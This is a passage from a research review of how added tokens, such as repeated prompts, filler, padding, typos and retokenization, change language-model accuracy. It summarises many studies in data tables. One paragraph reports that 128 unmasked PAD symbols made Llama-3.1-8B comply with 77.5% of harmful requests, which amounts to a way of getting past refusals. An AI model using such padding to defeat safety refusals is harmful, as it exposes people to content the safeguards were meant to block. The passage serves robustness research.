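If a second copy helps mainly by adding positions, it should not matter which words it contains. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the 15% of a prompt's tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text, placing them after the line "Pay attention to these key tokens:". For a question about farmers in Wyoming who hunt the hawks that eat their chickens, these tokens include "Wyoming", "chickens", "hunted" and "mice". A small added network uses the model's middle layers to estimate which tokens to repeat.

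They compared this with a full second copy and with two kinds of summary, one written by the model itself and one made by LLMLingua, a program that shortens text by deleting less important tokens. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Text after the original prompt | Added tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.9% |
| LLMLingua summary | 42 | 67.4% |
| The model's own summary | 42 | 67.9% |
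| Hard-to-predict tokens | 45 | 68.3% |
| Full second copy | 236 | 68.5% |

The selected tokens gave nearly the whole gain of a full copy with about a fifth of the added length. Among prompts with 42 to 45 added tokens, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. But the differences are small, and the comparison is not perfectly fair because, in the printed examples, the prompt with the selected tokens repeats the answer-format instruction at the end, while the summaries do not.

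In a stricter test on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Widjaja and colleagues kept the number of repeated tokens the same and changed only which tokens they repeated. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less than repeating hard-to-predict ones. This is close to a token-matched control, which keeps the token count the same but removes the feature under study. Its weakness is that the line introducing the tokens describes them as "key" even when they are random, which may direct the model's attention to useless words.

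Widjaja and colleagues also tested the second reading without the extra positions. They processed two full copies of the prompt, then deleted the first from the KV cache. This left a prompt of the original length in which every word had attended to the whole text. Average accuracy fell to 64.4%, lower than with no repetition. The method kept almost the full gain on medical exam questions but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by nearly eight points. The low average is weak evidence that the positions themselves are valuable, because models often put spare attention on the first tokens of a prompt, and deleting those can disrupt later computation.

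### Models that restate the question

Reasoning models often repeat the prompt themselves. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight reasoning models began between 71% and 86% of their GSM8K solutions by restating the question. This helps explain why repeating the prompt adds so little once a model reasons. A restatement is very similar to a second copy in the prompt. The model generates it one token at a time, but those tokens add little information to the prompt.

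DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered correctly 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% of the time when it did not. The questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty, so Hao and colleagues looked for ways to separate the effect of the restatement from the effect of the added length.

One analysis predicted whether an answer was correct from the length of the restatement and from how much the restatement raised the average probability per token that the model assigned to the text. The increase in probability was a significant predictor (p = 0.022) and length was not (p = 0.089). But most restatements were between 200 and 240 tokens long, so there was little variation in length from which to detect an effect. The average probability was higher with the restatement at every length, partly because copied text is easy to predict.

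The measured restatements averaged 219 tokens, but solutions that a different model wrote as training data were only 39 tokens longer with a restatement than without. The method that marks where a restatement ends may therefore have counted the start of the reasoning as part of the restatement.

Hao and colleagues found more direct evidence by cutting failed solutions in half and letting the model continue, either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". The phrase raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. A Qwen model without reasoning training did not improve. The phrase is only about ten tokens long, so the extra computation at its own positions can hardly explain the gain. But the experiment did not include another phrase of the same length, such as one inviting the model to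 check the arithmetic, which might also have corrected some failed solutions.

They also fine-tuned models on these solutions, which averaged 175 tokens with a restatement of the question and 136 without. Restatements raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 90.3% to 93.1%, but under the same strict scoring the DeepSeek model's score fell from 80.5% to 78.2%. A third set of solutions, with 39 tokens of filler in place of the restatement, would have shown whether Qwen's gain came from the restated question or the extra length.

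### The share due to token count

For the models up to early 2025 and the small open-weight models, the added tokens probably explain little of the gain from repeating a prompt. Adding dots instead did not reproduce it, repeating only the question after a passage had no effect, and changing the order of the prompt helped more than repeating part of it.

Token count could explain much more of the gain in some later models. For the five models that clearly gained from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, counting to 100 produced 77% to 97% of the gain from ten copies of the problem. For GPT-5.2, it produced only 14%. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, while the benefit from filler grows more gradually and levels off at about the same size. If so, GPT-5.2 has passed the threshold for repeats but can't yet make full use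 of filler.

These percentages are upper estimates of the share due to added positions, because two gains of the same size can have different causes. A second reading should matter relatively little in arithmetic, since the instructions come first and the model can start on many of the inner brackets as soon as it reaches them. On NameIndex, the request comes after the list, so even a model that uses filler well would probably gain much more from a second copy of the prompt than from dots.

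## When added length lowers accuracy

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can also make a model less accurate, even when the model can still recite every relevant sentence. The size of the loss depends heavily on the padding, the irrelevant tokens added to bring an input to a chosen length. For one small model, 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely lowered accuracy on a retrieval task, but padding multiple-choice questions with spaces to about 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy on those questions by 23 points.

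### Lower accuracy with the evidence intact

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each problem into evidence and a question and put padding between them. In their simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other tasks are the math test GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and the multiple-choice general-knowledge test MMLU.

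The researchers separately tested whether the models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite it, and accepted only perfect copies. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried spaces and masked positions. Masking stops the model from attending to the padding, but the padding still takes up positions, so the evidence stays just as far from the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy changed with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

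| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Spaces after the evidence | Spaces before the evidence | Masked positions after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

Putting the spaces before the evidence keeps the evidence next to the question. This more than halves the accuracy loss on the sums but makes no difference on GSM8K or MMLU, so distance explains only part of the harm. In the last column, masked positions did more damage than visible spaces on GSM8K and HumanEval, even though hiding irrelevant tokens should help if they do harm by attracting attention.

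Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the unpadded GSM8K score of their other small model, Mistral-7B, varies between 64% and 71% across the paper. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but losses of 20 to 50 points are far too large to be noise. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

In these experiments, the padding comes before the end of the question, so the model has little opportunity to use the extra positions productively. At the padding, the model can attend to the 50 values, but the prompt specifies which three to add only later. In MMLU, the padding sits between the problem and its answer options. Filler that raised accuracy in other studies came after the complete question.

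Three larger models were much less sensitive to spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right at 30,000 tokens, and GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the required format. Gemini's GSM8K score rose by 6 to 9 points at every length tested. The evidence for GSM8K includes worked steps, so Gemini could have done useful computation at the spaces, but a single run without further controls cannot establish that.

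### Masked positions are not ordinary text

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masking is not a valid way to measure the effect of length. The main experiment places a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt that ends by asking for the code. The padding is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Liu tests each prompt once with the padding visible and once with it masked, keeping the sentence with the code in the same place.

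Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens was between 0.96 and 0.99 with the padding visible and between 0.48 and 0.54 with it masked. The distance between evidence and question was the same in both conditions, so distance alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

Liu attributes the loss to an unfamiliar gap in token positions, not to length. Many open models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors so that their matching score depends on the distance between the two tokens. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds, some so slowly that moving a token by one place hardly changes the score. Normally, two tokens are far apart only when other tokens the model can read fill the space between them. With 30,000 masked tokens, the text might jump from position 100 to position 30,101 with nothing readable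 in between, and models are never trained on such jumps.

Alternatively, the visible padding may carry information about the evidence forward, as the dots did in DeepSeek V3. Masking would also prevent this, and Liu's experiments do not separate the two explanations. The effect also varies in size between models. For the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, masking typically reduced the probability of the correct code by only a tenth to a third.

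The evidence that added length barely lowers accuracy is narrower than the evidence for the masking result. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its accuracy with neutral text up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models kept theirs up to 4,000, and OLMo-2-1B had fallen to 91% by 2,048. The models also only had to copy a code, which is easier than solving a problem. On MMLU, Liu reproduced the loss that Du and colleagues had found. Adding 30,000 masked tokens lowered two models' accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

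A smaller MMLU test compared several kinds of padding directly. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Padding | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

The last result is evidence against the general claim that visible padding is harmless. It also casts doubt on Du and colleagues' reason for choosing spaces, which they expected to distract the model least. Thousands of consecutive spaces may be as unlike training text as a gap in the positions. If so, neither method isolates the effect of length. The spaces did no such damage at 2,048 tokens, so there may be a threshold, though this evidence comes from only one small model.

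Neutral text is the better test of length, and here it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so it is unknown how much of the larger losses at 30,000 tokens is due to length.

### Irrelevant text that competes with the evidence

Liu finds that in retrieval, a prompt's content affects accuracy far more than its length. When other statements about secret codes filled the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But at 32,000 tokens, about 50 of these statements gave a different code for the object in the question, so the question no longer had a single correct answer. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, statements that copied the format but named other objects had little effect. Much of the competition between statements is therefore contradiction, which adding a typo or a row of dots does not introduce.

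Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, provide better evidence that adding neutral text lowers accuracy. Their prompts contain one passage with the answer, some misleading passages on the same topic and some random passages from Wikipedia. In one experiment, they shortened the prompt from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing only random passages, keeping about 26,000 tokens of misleading ones. Until the prompt was down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as when they removed misleading passages instead.

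Both findings may be true because some added tokens receive far more attention than others. Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B and estimated that a token from a misleading passage receives about 340 times as much attention as one from a repeated filler sentence. A single neutral token takes almost no attention from the evidence, but 100,000 of them may take enough to lower accuracy.

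Added length seems to lower accuracy less in recent models. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on BABILong, which scatters simple facts through pages of unrelated books. Cutting the prompts to a quarter of their length while keeping all the facts raised accuracy from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than two points.

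The problem's position within the added text can still affect accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surrounded GSM8K problems with up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the problem came last, after other mathematics problems, accuracy stayed within about six points of the score without padding. When the problem was in the middle of neutral prose, three of five models stayed within four points of their score with the problem last, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at the two longer lengths.

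The accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens when the question was placed in the middle of solved mathematics problems. Almost all of its wrong answers (98%) matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. The model had most likely answered the wrong question, so the drop is a poor measure of its ability to do the arithmetic.

### Longer prompts and shorter reasoning

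A longer prompt adds positions for a reasoning model to process, but it can also remove thousands of forward passes from the model's reasoning, where computation matters most. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b then wrote an average of 11,876 tokens of reasoning instead of 24,180, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The four other models also wrote less, and their accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 6.7 points.

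The reasoning got shorter mostly because the models checked their first answer less. To see whether this explained the loss of accuracy, Rodionov and colleagues made Gemma 4 31B continue its finished reasoning with an instruction to check everything again. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% with the plays removed. So the irrelevant text also seems to make checking less effective.

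Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier mathematics problems. Padding a prompt by that much when the model is allowed to reason therefore increases the computation spent on the input while reducing the computation spent on reasoning.

### PAD symbols left unmasked by mistake

Some padding gets into experiments by accident. Software often processes prompts in batches and fills the shorter ones with PAD symbols so that all the prompts in a batch have the same length. The attention mask should hide these symbols, but if a programmer forgets to supply it, a widely used library treats them as real input.

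Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately reproduced the mistake of leaving padding unmasked. They put between 1 and 128 PAD symbols before the prompts of ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. With four or more symbols, the answers of both Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen became much less similar to reference answers. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave a sensible reply after four PAD symbols, an empty reply after eight, and unrelated words and digits after sixteen. The Gemma models maintained their answer quality at every padding length and sometimes scored slightly higher.

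The other outcomes were less regular. In Llama-3.1-8B, measured age bias fell as PAD symbols were added, while physical appearance bias in ambiguous questions rose up to 16 symbols and then fell. The model refused most harmful requests when fewer than 32 symbols were added, but complied with 77.5% of them at 128 symbols.

Length cannot plausibly explain a drop in accuracy from adding only four tokens. Models normally train with PAD symbols masked, so they don't learn to process unmasked ones. This also makes PAD symbols a poor choice for measuring extra computation, as Jang and colleagues' results with them suggest.

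If a batch in a typo experiment contains both the original and the misspelled prompts, the originals are usually shorter and so receive more PAD symbols. Without a mask, the padding would lower accuracy more on the originals, and the typos could appear harmless or even helpful.

### Tens of tokens and tens of thousands

The known gains from filler appear within tens to hundreds of tokens, whereas the shortest padding Du and colleagues tested was 3,750 tokens.

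| Padding | Place | Tokens | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, visible | after the question | counting to 100 | Opus 4.5 gains 12 points on arithmetic | Greenblatt |
| PAD symbols, unmasked | before the prompt | 4 or more | much worse answers from Llama 2, no loss of quality in Gemma | Himelstein and colleagues |
| Spaces, visible | in MMLU prompts | 4,096 | Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 23 points | Liu |
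| Spaces, visible | between evidence and question | 30,000 | Llama-3.1-8B loses 7 to 48 points, Gemini 2.0 gains 6 on GSM8K | Du and colleagues |
| Neutral text, visible | around the evidence | 32,000 | almost no loss in retrieval for Qwen2.5-1.5B | Liu |
| Neutral text, masked | around the evidence | 32,000 | the same model loses about 46 points | Liu |
| Shakespeare, visible | before the problem | 64,000 | five reasoning models lose 2.5 to 10 points | Rodionov and colleagues |

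The gains come mainly from large models that answer after reading filler placed after a complete question, while the largest losses come from small models with padding in other places. It would therefore be wrong to join these results into one curve that rises for a few hundred tokens and then falls. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 kept most of its gain when the filler counted to 3,000. None of these studies took a model that benefits from filler and tested it at lengths up to 30,000 tokens.

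At short lengths, ordinary padding seems to have little effect on a small model's accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems at token counts of 62 and 63. Accuracy was 69.4% on the original problems, 68.6% with inserted filler words and 66.2% with neutral padding words. With 500 problems, differences of this size could be noise.

A few typos in a short question add few tokens, so the losses seen at thousands of tokens are unlikely to be a concern. But if typos throughout a 20,000-token document raise its token count by 15%, they add 3,000 tokens, close to the shortest padding with which Du and colleagues found losses. The typos also damage words the model needs, so the experiment would mix the effects of added length with the difficulty of reading damaged text.

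## How typos and character noise add tokens

Typos usually add only a few tokens to a prompt, and most of these come before the model has processed the whole question. Accuracy mostly fell when experimenters changed a prompt's spelling or token boundaries. The clear gains came on tasks that depend on individual letters, digits or symbols, and the largest, 34 percentage points on addition and subtraction, needed no extra tokens.

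### How a typo changes the token count

Developers usually build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes as its tokens, each of which is one English letter or symbol, and finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, then repeats the search thousands of times. To split a prompt, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so common words become single tokens.

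A typo interrupts these merges. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is one token but becomes two, "you" and "neg", when misspelled as "youneg". Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, added far more tokens by inserting an invisible Unicode character after every letter, space and punctuation mark. The tokenizer can then no longer merge neighbouring letters, so "the" becomes six tokens, three letters and three invisible characters. They meant this to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot.

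Ordinary typos add much less. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* altered 10% of the words in GSM8K problems, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The average problem grew from 59 tokens to 62, though one of the paper's examples grew from 48 to 63. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) found that a 40% typo rate lengthened the input to BERT, an older language model, by about 30%.

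A 10% typo rate can mean that 10% of words contain an error, or that each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) used a per-character rate and found that character noise disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. This disturbance is measured as the edit distance between the original and noisy token sequences, which also counts replaced tokens and so does not give the rise in token count.

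Some of the most harmful typos may add no tokens. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which is as likely as 48 to have its own token. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapping characters turned a correct GSM8K answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The harm typos do can therefore vary independently of the number of tokens they add.

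### Why tokenizers split the same typo differently

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each. The models have the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but different tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens.

Tokenizers vary partly because developers build their vocabularies from different text. A tokenizer built from web pages may have a single token for "teh" because the typo appeared often enough, while one built from carefully edited text would split it. Tokenizers also follow different rules before any merging starts. Some group digits in threes, so that "1337" becomes "133" and "7", and others separate every digit. Their algorithms differ too. TokenMonster, for example, looks ahead and can revise a split instead of always taking the next merge.

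Two tokenizers can split a text with a typo into the same number of tokens but differ in which words they keep intact. After a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), multilingual BERT's tokenizer produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Both produce four tokens, but only multilingual BERT's tokenizer keeps "gün", the word for "day", intact.

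ByT5, the tokenizer with the smallest vocabulary, uses one token per byte, so replacing one English letter with another leaves the token count unchanged. Inserting a letter adds exactly one token.

The 14 models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages when the text contained noise such as typos, scanning errors and misplaced spaces. The number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word did not explain which models lost the most. ByT5, which uses the most tokens per word, lost 22% across all kinds of perturbation, the same as three models with ordinary vocabularies. TokenMonster lost the least, at 17%.

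One result does resemble a gain from added tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues inserted zero-width characters, which are invisible and three bytes long, the ByT5 model's accuracy rose by 11% of its original value in one comparison. But the main benchmark has only 40 base questions per language, so the rise may amount to three or four answers.

### Fragments inside the question

In "a youneg swan", the model processes "you" before "neg" and "swan", so it can identify the word at "neg" at the earliest. The typo adds a position, but the model has less information at "you" than it would have had at "young". Mathematics problems also tend to state the question in the last sentence, so fragments in earlier sentences are no better placed than filler before the question, and such filler did not help DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2.

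BERT has no causal mask, so it can use the whole text at every fragment. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, it still lost 20% of its accuracy on one task and 24% on another at a 40% typo rate. PIXEL, which processes text as an image, lost only 4% and 7%, and its input length hardly changed. The two models differ in more than their input, but the BERT result suggests that access to the whole text is not enough to make fragments useful.

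Part of the computation at the fragments goes into working out the intended word. Yang, Yang and colleagues (March 2026) studied this process in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with every character as a separate token. After each layer, they compared the residual stream at each character with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and noted the five best matches. For example, they counted "natural" as recovered if it was among the matches anywhere in the question "What is natural gas?"

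| Model | Original tokens recovered | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

The ranges cover four sets of questions. Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses far more accuracy, so the peak recovery rate is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. When recovery happens seems to matter more, since Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others in much later layers.

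To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's vector from the residual streams at its letters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started at an early layer but hardly changed when they started at a late one. They also masked attention between the letters of a word. Masking in the first five layers reduced recovery, and masking from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy. Their mask also stops each letter from attending to itself, so some of the loss may come from that disruption.

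More distant context also helps. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and looked for neurons that respond more strongly to typos than to correct text or to correct words split into the same number of tokens. They found many in the middle layers, where models draw on the wider sentence. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons with the strongest response lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with one typo and from 100% to 84% on correct definitions, so these neurons do more than repair typos.

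The model may still do other useful work at the fragments. If it has recovered a word by its tenth layer, it can use the remaining layers at the word's last fragment to work on the question, as it would at an ordinary token. The added positions are the earlier fragments, where the word is still incomplete.

### Noise in the answer options

Multiple-choice prompts that put the options after the question are a harder case, because a typo in an option can allow extra computation but can also damage the words the model has to compare. For example, if a typo splits the option "photosynthesis" into five tokens, the model can attend to the entire question at each one.

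The available results show a net loss in performance. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on prompts split into single characters. The models kept 89%, 77% and 59% of their original performance on multiple-choice tests, and 93%, 83% and 65% on tests with free-form answers. If extra positions helped these models much, the benefit should have been clearer on the multiple-choice tests, where the models had to answer directly without writing anything first. Zheng and colleagues suspect that free-form answers help because the model soon has its own normally tokenized text to build on.

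Models this small get little reliable benefit from filler either, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones. To isolate the effect in a model that does use filler, an experimenter could put the same typos in the answer options and test the options both before and after the question. Both versions would add the same number of tokens, but reordering would affect the clean prompts too, so each order would need its own clean baseline.

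### The same text in more tokens

A typo changes the letters as well as the tokens, while retokenization keeps the text the same and splits it into different valid tokens, usually more of them. For example, "probable" can be a single token or the pair "prob" and "able".

Zheng and colleagues tested retokenization on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either randomly or into single characters. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept on average.

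| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models cope impressively well with such splits, given that they had never trained on them. But more tokens went with lower performance. The score rose in only three of the 120 comparisons behind the table, by two points at most. When Zheng and colleagues varied how finely they split the text, performance generally declined as the number of tokens rose (p = 0.003).

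Llama-3.1-8B also had trouble telling retokenized words from typos. Given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, it identified the misspelled one 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. It still repeated 92% of the retokenized words correctly. Retokenization is therefore a reasonable way to study how typos affect a model through tokenization alone.

Zhuo and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K with nine models, including larger ones. English tokens average about four characters, so splitting the problems into single characters produced roughly four times as many tokens.

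| Model | Ordinary tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

All nine models lost accuracy, and the smallest lost the most. But the prompts let them write out their reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about extra computation.

### Gains from letters and digits

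Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks on which unusual tokens might help, and found four for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Other tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% | +7.7 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% | +14.3 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | +33.7 |

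Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write commas, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. This gives each token a fixed place value, and the arithmetic score nearly doubles. Length doesn't explain the gain, because both groupings produce four tokens.

The other three tasks used single characters, which do add tokens. For counting letters and matching initials, better access to the letters is the obvious explanation. A model that receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens has to recall its spelling, while separate letters put the spelling in the prompt.

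It is less clear why single characters helped on the code task. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they help the model read code, perhaps by exposing its exact symbols. But describing what a program does depends less on spelling than counting letters does, and the request comes before the code, so the model could work on the request at every added position. Filler also helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code. A control could add the same number of tokens as dots after the options, or split the code at random into the same number of tokens. Without such a control, extra computation remains a possible explanation, although the model that did better on code with single characters did worse with them on almost every other benchmark.

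### Problems solved only after retokenization

Jain, Day and Can reported in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (June 2026) that retokenization can lead a model to solutions it does not otherwise find. They gave OLMo-2 7B each problem in 151 versions, the ordinary one and 150 with randomly split tokens, and had it write its most likely answer to each. For comparison, they gave it the ordinary prompt and sampled its answers with some randomness, the usual way to get varied attempts.

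Retokenizing the prompts lowered the model's average success rate, and the model failed more often as the prompts were split further. But it solved some of HumanEval's 164 problems only when the prompts were retokenized.

The gain seems to come from the variety of prompts rather than from the extra tokens. On five problems that Jain and colleagues examined closely, 20 of 1,280 retokenized prompts produced a working program, and 13 of those 20 were for the same problem. Any small change to a prompt can change the program the model writes, and with so many attempts a few will succeed.

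They then took the successful prompts and merged their tokens back together one step at a time, keeping each merge if the program still worked. This produced 459 further successful versions for three of the problems, all with fewer tokens than the prompts they came from. How the text was split apparently mattered more than the number of tokens.

Prompts with typos averaged fewer tokens than retokenized prompts but led to more solved problems for the same number of attempts. Ordinary random sampling, which adds no tokens to the prompt, led to the most. Jain and colleagues think typos beat retokenization because changing the wording as well as the tokens produces more varied programs.

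### What noise costs

The invisible characters that Zhuo and colleagues insert add far more tokens than typos do. A 240-character GSM8K problem has about 60 tokens normally, 480 with one invisible character after each visible one, and 960 with three. If token count alone could raise accuracy, increases this large would probably show it.

| Model | Clean | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
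| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Splitting the words into single characters explains little of the drop. Qwen3-30B scored 91.4% on the same problems when they were split but had no noise, about three points lower than on the unsplit problems. Adding the first set of invisible characters lowered its score by another 48 points.

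The kind of token matters as well as the number. Repeating one invisible character did much less harm than drawing at random from all 256. Similarly, in the filler experiments, scrambled tokens worked less well than regular ones.

In one case, more tokens did go with higher accuracy. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the visible letter "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B scored 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters, which hid the original text. Forcing every character into its own token lengthened the prompt and removed the anomaly, probably because the model could then separate the noise from the text, not because it had more positions.

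Noise can also change how much a model writes. When an invisible character followed each visible one, Qwen3-30B began 67% of its replies by writing out a cleaned version of the problem. Telling it to do this raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. Part of any extra computation in such an experiment therefore happens while the model writes its reply.

The broadest evidence on realistic typos comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors on the keyboard layouts of different languages. They tested 18 open models on five tasks, and typos consistently lowered performance. Performance fell most when models had to reason or generate text, and less when they only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

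### Looking for a gain behind the losses

A net loss does not prove that the added tokens are useless, because the damage to the words could outweigh a small gain from the tokens. Some experiments in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* come close to separating these two effects.

One study placed typos either in the relevant part of a mathematics problem or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Typos in the relevant part lowered the accuracy of four small models by 21 points. Typos in the irrelevant sentence also create fragments but damage nothing the model needs, and they showed no sign of improving accuracy, which was 2.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated scanning errors are informative for the same reason, since their fragments are more familiar to models. On Llama-3.3-70B, they broke up more tokens than typos did, and GSM8K accuracy was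 93% at the higher error rate, compared with 95% on clean text.

The paper's padding test, in which Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding words, also included typos at the same average length of 62 tokens. The model scored 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. The paper concludes that broken words, not length, cause the loss, but this comparison is weak support because the model did better with swapped letters than with padding, and each typo score differs from the padding score by only about ten problems out of 500. In the paper's main results, the same model at the same typo rate lost 18 points from wrong keys and 28 from swapped letters, far larger effects than in the padding test.

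The paper also took 4,160 examples that the models solved without typos and predicted which ones they would get wrong with typos. Among prompts with equally broken-up text, those that gained more tokens failed less often (odds ratio 0.61). This is more likely because the analysis pools four benchmarks than because added tokens protect accuracy. At the same typo rate, a long passage gains more tokens than a short problem, and typos did the least harm on BoolQ, the benchmark with passages. The analysis also leaves out every question that a model got wrong without typos, so it cannot show whether typos turned wrong answers into right ones.

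GPT-4o came closest to gaining from typos. When it had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it solved 42 of 100 clean problems, 50 with wrong-key typos and 40 with swapped letters. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the higher score, since both kinds of typo add about the same number of tokens and filler didn't clearly improve GPT-4o's arithmetic. The eight-problem difference could easily be chance. The Haiku models' apparent gain came from the grading.

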